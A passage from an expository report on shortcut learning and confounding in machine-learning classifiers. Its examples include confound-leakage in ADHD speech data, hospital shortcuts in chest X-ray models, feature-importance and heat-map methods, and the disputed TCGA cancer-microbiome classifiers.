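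Removing a confound can itself inflate the score. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied confound regression, which predicts each feature from the confounds with a linear model and subtracts that prediction. They tried to identify people with ADHD from 6,016 speech features in recordings of 126 people. The AUROC was 0.71 before adjustment, 0.86 after adjusting for age, sex, education and depression, and 0.91 after adjusting for depression alone.

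Depression was strongly associated with ADHD in this sample, and the adjustment had written information about it into the speech features. A simple invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a speech feature is either 1 or 0, and that it is 1 for 50% of depressed people and 52% of the others. For a yes-or-no confound, confound regression amounts to subtracting each group's average:

| | Feature was 1 | Feature was 0 |
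| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Not depressed | 0.48 | −0.52 |

The two groups now have the same average, but you can tell from the exact value who is depressed, and a decision tree can exploit these tiny differences. In the ADHD data the features were continuous, and Hamdan and colleagues attribute the leak to the features' irregular distributions, which the adjustment had shifted apart. They found no such inflation with linear classifiers.

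The team fitted the adjustment only on the training folds, but the depression score can still reach the classifier, because adjusting a test person's features requires that person's score.

To check for the leak, the researchers shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which destroys any relation to ADHD, and then adjusted for depression. Without a leak, the AUROC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.84. A result near 0.5 would not have ruled out a leak, because shuffling failed to expose the leak in one of their simulations.

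They advise comparing scores with and without adjustment and investigating any increase after adjustment. An increase can be legitimate, since removing a confound sometimes uncovers a signal it had masked. Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues saw such an increase when predicting cognitive test results from speech, and concluded that it came from confound-leakage (*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, 2025).

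### External tests

An external test uses data collected independently of the training data. The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers' AUROC fell to 0.76 on such a test, and even that may overstate how well they detect the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is related to the label in both datasets, it will raise the external score too. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease.

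The audio study shows how an external dataset can share a confound. Coppock and colleagues also trained and tested their audio model on another group's recordings, where it had an AUROC of 0.68. In that dataset, 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of uninfected people, so predicting infection only from whether someone had symptoms would give an AUROC of about 0.675. The audio model may have detected little beyond the presence of symptoms. A model using the full list of symptoms and demographic data reached 0.81.

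The six image datasets that Grommelt and colleagues examined share a weakness, although different teams collected them. A detector could do well on several of them by treating JPEG compression as the sign of a real photograph.

A low external score is ambiguous too. The new hospital may define the disease differently or have sharper images, and accuracy can fall just because the base rate has changed. The audit later in the report separates the effect of the base rate from a real loss of discrimination.

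Test data are most informative when the suspected confound is absent or reversed. Suppose hospital A supplied 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives in a new test set. The classifier that recognises only the hospital would drop from 90% accuracy to 10%, while one that relied on the genuine sign would stay at 70%.

It is better to avoid the confound when collecting the data. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. Both classes should also come from the same period and go through the same processing. Differences in time are easy to overlook. In tests of whether a language model was trained on a particular text, for example, the texts known to be absent from its training data are often newer than the rest.

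## Why models learn shortcuts

A confound makes a shortcut possible, but it does not force a classifier to use it. The same images may contain both real signs of disease and traces of the hospital where they were taken. Which of these the classifier uses depends on how training works.

A neural network starts with random weights. Training repeatedly measures its error on labelled cases and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This reinforces any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the developers intended the network to use it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of object texture, which is usually enough to classify a photograph. Standard networks rely on it so heavily that they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

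Learning a shortcut also leaves less error to push the network towards the real signal. Under the logistic loss, a standard measure of error, each case pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a real signal is right in all of 100 cases and a shortcut is right in 95. At first p is 0.5 for every case, so the total pull towards the real signal is 100 × 0.5 = 50. Once the network follows the shortcut with 95% confidence, 1 − p is 0.05 in the 95 cases where the shortcut is right and 0.95 in the other 5, so the pull falls to 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5. If the shortcut is right in 99 cases and the network is 99% confident in it, the pull falls to about 2.

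### Competing definitions

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses probability to define a similar idea, in which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in actual use. Other researchers call a feature a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal.

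*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes a definition of a shortcut that compares two features, A and B, in one trained model. A pair of cases scores 1 if the model gives both the same answer and 0 if it doesn't, and then loses 1 if their true labels match. S_A is the average score for pairs that differ in A but match in B, and S_B is the average for pairs that differ in B but match in A. A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A < S_B, and the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

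Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest cavity, with a drainage tube that is visible on later X-rays. Suppose a classifier responds only to the tube, although the collapsed lung is visible too. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the definition.

| Definition | Is the tube a shortcut? |
| --- | --- |
| Fails on different data | Not at another hospital where most patients already have tubes, but yes in an emergency department where nobody has one yet |
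| Non-causal correlation | Unclear, because the disease leads to the tube but the tube does not cause the disease |
| Comparative | Yes for this classifier, but no for one that relies on the lung |

Under the comparative definition, pairs that differ only in the tube have the same label, but the classifier gives them different answers, so S_A = 0 − 1 = −1. Pairs that differ only in the lung have different labels, but the classifier gives them the same answer, so S_B = 1. The bias is 1, which is the maximum.

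Each definition has a weakness. The first depends on which new data someone tests the model on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, note that a model relying on common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. If the causal definition requires the feature to cause the label, it also makes the collapsed lung's appearance on the X-ray a shortcut, because that appearance is an effect of the disease. The comparative definition is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it, so even ordinary mistakes count as shortcut learning.

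If the classifier is supposed to detect collapsed lungs, a chest tube is a shortcut at every hospital, because it shows only that a doctor has already found the collapse.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They created artificial data in which they could vary the two separately.

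Each case had a core feature and a shortcut feature. Both were noisy numbers whose sign pointed to one of two classes. The core feature's sign was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut's was right no more often than that. The researchers embedded both numbers in a list of 100 inputs and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. Scaling up a feature this way makes a model learn it faster. In a linear model, a feature ten times larger initially changes the output 100 times as fast, because its weight grows ten times as fast and each unit of weight has ten times the effect.

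Researchers trained networks on 3,200 cases with two features, one of them a shortcut. They then measured the networks' reliance on each feature with 900 test points covering all combinations of the two. Because the features were correlated, even the optimal classifier would use the shortcut a little, so they defined shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

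When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times, deeper networks were more biased. Linear models showed little bias. Rescaling a feature doesn't change which linear rule has the lowest error, so training a linear model for long enough can correct its early reliance on the more available feature.

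A classifier that relies on a shortcut like this loses little accuracy on ordinary test data. With the 85% shortcut, the best possible classifier would be about 91% accurate, and one that used only the shortcut would be 85% accurate.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for how the two properties trade off in a simple nonlinear network. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

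a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut would need only about 1.24 times the amplification of the core feature. A shortcut that is right 60% of the time would need about five times. The proof relies on several approximations and establishes the direction of the bias, but not that it is large enough to matter.

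Experiments on images suggest that a network can favour a more noticeable feature over a more predictive one. Researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a feature. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. They also trained the network on pictures of birds, where the bird was 99% predictive of the label and the background's predictivity varied. As the backgrounds became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on those images.

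In real data, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the researchers strengthened its correlation with the true label. One shortcut can also reduce a model's reliance on another. In *MiMu* (2025), image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and adding watermarks reduced their reliance on backgrounds.

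### Training dynamics and model size

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can keep a small network from learning a real signal. Every input is +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third input equals the label in most cases. The network learns this third input first, at an exponential rate. It then classifies most cases so confidently that they contribute little to further training, and it stalls in learning the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even when the data would be enough to learn the real rule without the shortcut.

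The proof assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule without forgetting the shortcut.

The persistent exceptions may even help. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The table shows the share of 30 runs that at some point reached 100% accuracy on cases where the shortcut was always wrong. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions.)

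| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training cases | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has learned the shortcut, most of the remaining training signal comes from the exceptions, and a two-layer network has enough capacity to learn the real rule in response. They haven't tested this explanation causally. Their result is also a poor argument for unbalanced data in general. At 50% the shortcut carries no information, so the failures there must have another cause, such as memorising the training cases. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of the 21 two-layer, two-head runs that succeeded at 90% later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

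Deeper networks were more biased toward shortcuts in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but here depth helped networks stop relying on the shortcut. One plausible reason is that their core feature was wrong 10% of the time, so networks gained little by switching to it, whereas the sum rule explains every exception. Larger models therefore don't always rely less on shortcuts, and in the fake-news audit covered later, the larger model relied on the shortcut more.

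Training settings also affect how much a model relies on shortcuts. Li and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the class 90% of the time. Networks learned colour first and the digits later, and smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the shortcut bias. Ordinary test accuracy differed little, at 98.1% with batches of 128 images and 97.1% when every step used all the data. Both are well above the 90% available from colour alone, so both networks had learned a lot about the digits. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger training steps also reduce reliance on spurious features across various datasets and network designs.

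### Hospital recognition in pneumonia detection

Zech and colleagues studied a shortcut in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the other two. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for a scan, and the hospital's pneumonia labels included cases that a radiologist had described only as possible.

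A network trained to recognise the source was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. The researchers trained another network to detect pneumonia, using images from both:

| Test images | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set. The network's score of 0.931 on that set was high because it could also rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Its score fell to 0.815 on Indiana's images, but it did about as well there as within Mount Sinai, so the drop doesn't mean that it read Indiana's images unusually badly.

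Networks trained at a single source performed worse elsewhere. The NIH network's AUROC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither was significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and changed only how the cases were distributed:

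| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Making the hospital more predictive of the label raised the internal score but not the external one. The Indiana scores fell, possibly because the model relied on the shortcut instead of real signal, but with so few cases the fall could be chance.

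### Concentrated and diffuse shortcuts

One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the left or right side. This shortcut is concentrated in one place, so developers can crop it out or cover it and retrain. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in its final layer each identified the source with at least 95% certainty. These regions draw on overlapping parts of the image, so the count may overstate how widespread the clues were. Still, scanner settings and image compression can leave traces throughout an image, which creates a diffuse shortcut.

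Text also has both kinds of shortcut. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists some based on single words and others based on writing style. A newspaper's name is easy to delete from an article, but its house style is spread over punctuation, sentence length and word choice. Removing the style would mean rewriting the article, which could also destroy the real signal.

Deleting the most obvious cues does little to remove a shortcut that is spread across many cues. Suppose two newspapers differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 independent style cues. A classifier can identify the newspaper 56% of the time from one cue and 93% of the time from all 100. If half the cues are deleted, its accuracy only falls to 86%.

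Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two kinds directly. They added either faint noise or a small square to chest X-rays so that it predicted pneumothorax. They then measured the gap in recall between test images where the added feature agreed with the training pattern and those where it contradicted it. These are the gaps when the correlation in training was 95%:

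| Training method | Noise everywhere | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| CutMix, which replaces patches with parts of other images | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Guidance from a network trained on clean images | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

CutMix often covers or moves a square, but it can't remove noise present in every patch. The third method, which the paper introduces, worked better but requires a set of images free of the shortcut. Some of the remaining gap for noise may come from damage to the image, since even a network trained without an added shortcut had a gap of 0.13.

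Removing a shortcut from inside the network is also difficult. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers typically encode the shortcut while later ones lose the core feature, but the pattern varies with the dataset and the network's design. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that traces of a bias can persist in a network's internal representation after researchers try to remove it.

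When a shortcut's traces are spread throughout the input, matching examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label is usually more practical than erasing the traces. The pneumonia study used a balanced training set to do this matching.

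## Finding the features behind the score

Matching only works for a shortcut that someone has already identified. To find others, developers have to infer which features the classifier uses from its weights, from how its output changes when the inputs are altered, or from how well a new version performs without some of those features. These methods often give different answers, mostly because features carry overlapping information.

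### Testing named features

Suppose a fracture classifier has three yes-or-no features, and half the patients have a fracture. The scanner model predicts the correct label for 90% of patients. The department code always matches the scanner model, because each department has its own scanner. A dark line on the bone predicts the correct label for 70% of patients, and its errors are unrelated to those of the scanner model. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

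There are four common ways to measure how much a feature matters:

- The coefficient is the feature's weight in a linear model such as this one.
- A single-feature model is a new classifier trained on that feature alone.
- Permutation importance is the drop in the score when developers shuffle the feature's values among the test cases, without retraining.
- Removal and retraining means deleting the feature, training a new classifier on the rest and comparing the two scores.

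If the features are coded as +1 and −1, a feature that is right with probability q gets a coefficient of ln(q / (1 − q)). That is 0.85 for the line and 2.20 for the scanner. The scanner and the department are interchangeable, so any two coefficients for them that add up to 2.20 give the same predictions. The usual penalty on large coefficients splits the total evenly between them.

| | Scanner | Department | Scanner and department | Line |
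| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Drop in accuracy after shuffling | 10 points | 10 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Drop after removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 20 points | 0 |

The full classifier is 90% accurate, and the scanner and department determine every prediction. Yet removing one column at a time makes every feature look unimportant. Shuffling only the scanner column lowers accuracy by 10 points. For half the patients, the shuffled value contradicts the department code, so the two cancel out and the prediction depends on the line, which is right 70% of the time. If ten columns recorded the scanner in some form, each would have a coefficient of 0.22, well below the line's.

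The remedy is to group strongly correlated columns and shuffle or remove each group as a whole. This also avoids testing the classifier on impossible patients, such as one whose department doesn't own the scanner that took the image. A complex model's output for such a patient can be arbitrary, because the training data contained no patients like that.

Coefficients and permutation importance show which features the existing classifier uses, while single-feature models and retraining show which features a classifier could use. After developers remove the scanner and the department, the new classifier is 70% accurate because it uses the line, but the old one may not have used it. The same caution applies to the tribunal judgments, where a phrase classifier did almost as well when retrained without the giveaways, and to deleting the top 1,000 words in the fake-news audit described later.

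Coefficients also depend on units. Recording age in days instead of years makes its coefficient 365 times smaller without changing any prediction, so developers should put all features on a common scale before comparing their coefficients.

Single-feature models understate the value of features that work best in combination, such as the leaking columns in the Bondora loan data. A feature can be essential without predicting the label by itself. Suppose a disease shifts the brightness of a bone by +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, but X-ray exposure adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2. Bone brightness alone gives 69% accuracy. The brightness of an empty corner depends only on the exposure, so alone it gives 50%. Subtracting the corner from the bone gives 100%. A linear classifier would weight the corner as heavily as the bone, with the opposite sign. Someone inspecting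 the weights might conclude that the classifier relies on an artefact, when it is using the corner to correct for the exposure.

### Heat maps for images

Shuffling one pixel of an image among patients tells developers very little. For images they usually produce heat maps, which show how much each region contributed to one prediction. There are several ways to compute them:

- Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.
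- Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.
- Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the output changes.
- LIME makes many altered copies of an image and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for them.
- SHAP adds the features in many different orders and averages how much each one changes the output.

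Overlapping features cause the same problem here. If two corners of an X-ray both carry the hospital's marker, covering one may leave the output unchanged. Gradients can also shrink when the classifier is very confident. For a logistic output p, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Developers can avoid this by taking the gradient of the sum that the classifier converts into p.

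A heat map shows where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the map highlights the lungs, the classifier may have detected pneumonia or traces of the scanner in that part of the image. The pneumonia study's network could identify the hospital from most regions of an image, so a map centred on the lungs would not have ruled out reliance on clues to the hospital. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), a review of shortcut detection, warns that Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME often fail to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and that explanations can be plausible but misleading.

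### Clustering heat maps and editing inputs

Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one by one, and a shortcut that affects a few per cent of cases is easy to miss in a small sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, proposed sorting them automatically. (Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his handler's posture and expression.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, has four steps:

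1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same coarse size.
3. Group maps that have a similar pattern.
4. Have a person look at a few images from each group.

The researchers applied the method to an older type of image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. One group of heatmaps highlighted an area near the bottom edge of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse after they removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

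Clustering works best for shortcuts that appear in a consistent place. A tag in a random position would produce maps with little in common, and blur across a whole picture might produce no distinctive pattern. A person also has to recognise that a cluster is suspicious.

Editing the input, such as by pasting the tag onto a car, usually gives the most direct evidence of what a classifier uses, because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between COVID-19 X-rays, and Grommelt and colleagues compressed real photographs.

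Editing an input can damage the real signal, as compressing a generated image might, and a duplicate clue elsewhere in the input can hide the edit's effect. Some edits require a generative model. Pathak and colleagues describe work that alters brain scans to look as if they came from a different demographic group. But if most of the older patients in the training data were scanned on the same machine, a model that makes a brain look older may also add that machine's traces.

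### Shortcuts nobody suspects

An edit can test only a feature that someone has already thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps and other feature attributions, tests of whether a concept that a person names affects the output, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

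The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

Prior suspicion matters so much because someone who suspects a tag can add it to an image and check whether the heat moves there. Without that suspicion, they see only maps of ordinary images, most of which may not contain the tag. Heat maps are still useful, but a clean-looking set of them is weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcut.

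Newer methods try to flag shortcuts without a person having to guess what they are. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) developed one for data such as heart recordings and motion-sensor readings in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*. They added a spike to the first time point of every positive training case, but not to the test cases. On one dataset of hand movements, this lowered test accuracy from 90% to 49%.

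For each class, their method averages the gradient of the model's error at every time point t over all the training cases and takes the absolute value, δₜ. The score is the largest value divided by the sum of all of them:

max δₜ / Σ δₜ.

A score near 1 means the gradient is concentrated at a single moment. With a threshold of 0.15, the method found the spike in 19 of the 24 altered datasets and flagged none of the 24 original versions. In four of the altered datasets, it also flagged the class without the spike.

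This is an easy test because Ibarra and colleagues started with 40 datasets and kept only the 24 in which the spike clearly affected the model. The threshold is also just above the highest score on the clean data, 0.146, and they don't describe choosing it on separate datasets. More importantly, the method only detects concentration, so it would miss a shortcut spread over the whole recording and could flag a real signal confined to one moment.

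### Cancer signatures from implausible microbes

When features have names, a person can notice one that makes no sense. Researchers came to question a well-known set of cancer classifiers this way.

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, looked for microbial DNA and RNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US collection of sequencing data from cancer patients. They took the reads (short sequenced fragments) that did not match the human genome and compared them with a database of microbes, which gave them read counts for 17,625 samples and 1,993 genera, or groups of related species. They normalised the counts and trained a separate classifier to distinguish each cancer type from all the others. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, note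 that the study reported distinctive signatures for 32 of 33 cancer types and that most of its models were 95 to 100% accurate.

Accuracy was a weak measure here because each cancer was rare in the collection. For example, only 79 samples were adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) point out in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that after the strictest removal of suspected contaminants, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than always giving the more common answer. A classifier for a rare cancer can fail this test even if it ranks patients well.

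The adrenal model passed. It found 96% of the cases with a precision of 71%. But its most important feature was Hepandensovirus, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans. The feature's importance score was 9,431, compared with 973 for the next one. Other models had equally strange top features:

| Cancer | Top feature | Where it is normally found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bladder | Leucothrix | Marine algae |
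| Cervix | Velarivirus | Grapevines |
| Colon | Tritimovirus | Cereals |
| Prostate | Ignicoccus | Hydrothermal vents |
| Melanoma of the eye | Thalassomonas | Diseased coral |

An odd feature is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault. For example, the database might have given a real human microbe the wrong name, and the classifier would still work. Gihawi and colleagues say the implausible genera alone were "not a fatal flaw", but prompted them to look more closely.

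A plausible feature doesn't prove that a model is sound, either. The top feature for liver cancer was the genus that includes the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of the disease. But Gihawi and colleagues found that this model had a precision of only 40% and was no more accurate than always answering "no".

### Human DNA counted as bacterial

To find out why a crustacean virus would predict adrenal cancer, the critics went back to the raw data. They found two separate faults.

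The first was in the read counts. Programs that match reads to the human genome miss some of them, so the leftover reads still included a lot of human DNA. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three cancer types with a newer, complete human genome, they found another 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample on average.

Poore and colleagues had classified the leftover reads with Kraken, a program that looks for exact matches of at least 31 DNA letters. Their database held almost 60,000 microbial genomes but no human one. Many of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts, which sometimes contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken therefore classified human reads that matched these stretches as bacterial.

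A single stray human sequence in a bacterial genome can match tens or hundreds of thousands of human reads. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that these sequences are often repeats that occur in very many places in the human genome.

Gihawi and colleagues traced this in one bladder tumour, for which the original study had reported 327,985 reads of Streptococcus. With a database that contained the human genome and only finished bacterial genomes, they found one. They then rebuilt the error on purpose:

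1. They made a database of all 10,270 Streptococcus genomes that were public in 2016, drafts included, without a human genome.
2. In the same tumour, 1,434,287 pairs of reads now matched Streptococcus.
3. They compared those reads with the human genome, and 98.1% of them matched it.
4. They added the human genome to the database, and the Streptococcus count fell to 10,792.

The problem was general. In bladder cancer, 98.5% of the original counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high.

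This fault undermines the claim that the samples contained these microbes, but it doesn't explain the classifiers' scores. Miscounted human reads predict cancer type only if something makes them differ between cancers. The fault also doesn't explain Hepandensovirus, which had almost no reads to miscount.

### A normalisation step that tagged the cancers

In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no Hepandensovirus reads, and the other had two. No classifier could have learned anything useful from those counts, but the classifiers were trained on normalised values.

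The team had normalised the counts in two steps to remove differences between sequencing centres and other technical effects. Voom, a tool designed for measuring gene activity, normally converts a count r in a sample with R reads in total into

log₂((r + 0.5) / (R + 1) × 10⁶).

The 0.5 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also turns every zero into a number that varies between samples. The second step, supervised normalisation, shifts the values to remove estimated technical effects.

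After both steps, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the same value for Hepandensovirus, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had that value or a lower one. The rule "adrenal cancer if the value is 3.078874655 or less" therefore finds 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples. Used as a yes-or-no classifier, the rule has an AUROC of about 0.95. Its precision is 48%, and it makes 85 errors, compared with 79 for a classifier that never predicts adrenal cancer.

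The original authors answered that the differences in the normalised values, about 0.006, were not significant. Gihawi and colleagues replied that the learning algorithm doesn't need large differences. It used decision trees, which can exploit tiny differences, as they did in the confound-leakage study.

Other columns showed similar patterns. None of the 906 head and neck samples had any reads of the virus genus Mulikevirus, but after normalisation the 70 normal tissue samples had lower values than any of the tumours. For Ignicoccus, the raw counts differed slightly, with a median of one read in prostate cancers and zero in other cancers. After normalisation, the medians were 5.82 and 4.49.

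To test how well a classifier could perform using only such tags, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 rare genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original code. The resulting classifiers for 32 cancer types had a median recall of 94% and a median specificity of 90%. Fourteen of them matched or exceeded the published models' area under the curve.

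Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, object that such a pattern does not by itself prove leakage. Their counterexample is a common transformation that, here, adds 1 to every count, divides each result by the geometric mean of its sample, and takes the logarithm. The zero in a sample with counts of (0, 50, 50) becomes −2.62, while the zero in a sample with counts of (0, 5, 5) becomes −1.19, so the transformed value carries information about the other two microbes. As Austin and Korem note, the transformation uses one sample at a time, so it can't leak information from the labels or from other patients.

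The objection is correct in principle. Zeros in some columns can acquire legitimate information from other columns, so the test with all-zero counts is less conclusive than it looks. But the objection doesn't fit the adrenal cancers well. Their other read counts would have differed, so a value calculated from each sample's own contents should have differed too. A number identical to nine decimal places in 71 tumours more likely reflects something they shared, such as the centre or hospital that handled them. Gihawi and colleagues acknowledge they don't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong.

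### The original authors' defence

Most of the original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, *Oncogene*, 2024). They say that cancer types were never an input to the normalisation. To test whether normalisation was responsible for the scores, they trained classifiers separately on the raw and the normalised data from each of seven sequencing centres, because data from a single centre has no differences between centres to correct. The AUROCs were equivalent in every comparison, and the two sets of classifiers relied on significantly similar features. If normalisation had created the signal, the classifiers trained on the raw data should have done much worse.

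They also looked for human DNA in the original database and found it in 583 of 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. They dropped all 145 genera that included an affected genome and retrained the classifiers on the rest. The confidence intervals of the new and old scores overlapped. They argue that much of the fall in read counts came from the critics' use of a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020.

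Their most direct argument used the critics' own method. They used the newer genome to remove human reads, classified the rest with the critics' database, and kept only 294 genera with known links to humans or strong evidence of being present. A classifier choosing among all the cancer types still had a balanced accuracy of 83% on tumours, while always guessing the most common type would be right for 8% of them. The average AUROC for distinguishing pairs of cancers was 0.97.

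This is strong evidence that normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because something in the raw counts also predicts the cancer type. It doesn't show that the signal comes from microbes living in tumours. Sepich-Poore and colleagues concede that sequencing centres and hospitals handled different mixes of cancers, and that correcting for them could in theory have introduced information about cancer type. They consider the effect minimal because the raw data did equally well within each centre.

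But each centre received samples from many hospitals. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, found that within a centre, the label of the site that supplied the tissue predicted the cancer type on its own, with a median AUROC of 0.92. If each hospital leaves its own contamination on its samples, a classifier could identify the hospital and infer the cancer from it. Such contamination is plausible because Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues found that contaminants in TCGA carry a distinct signature for each sequencing centre. Holding out whole hospitals would test this more directly than comparing raw with normalised data.

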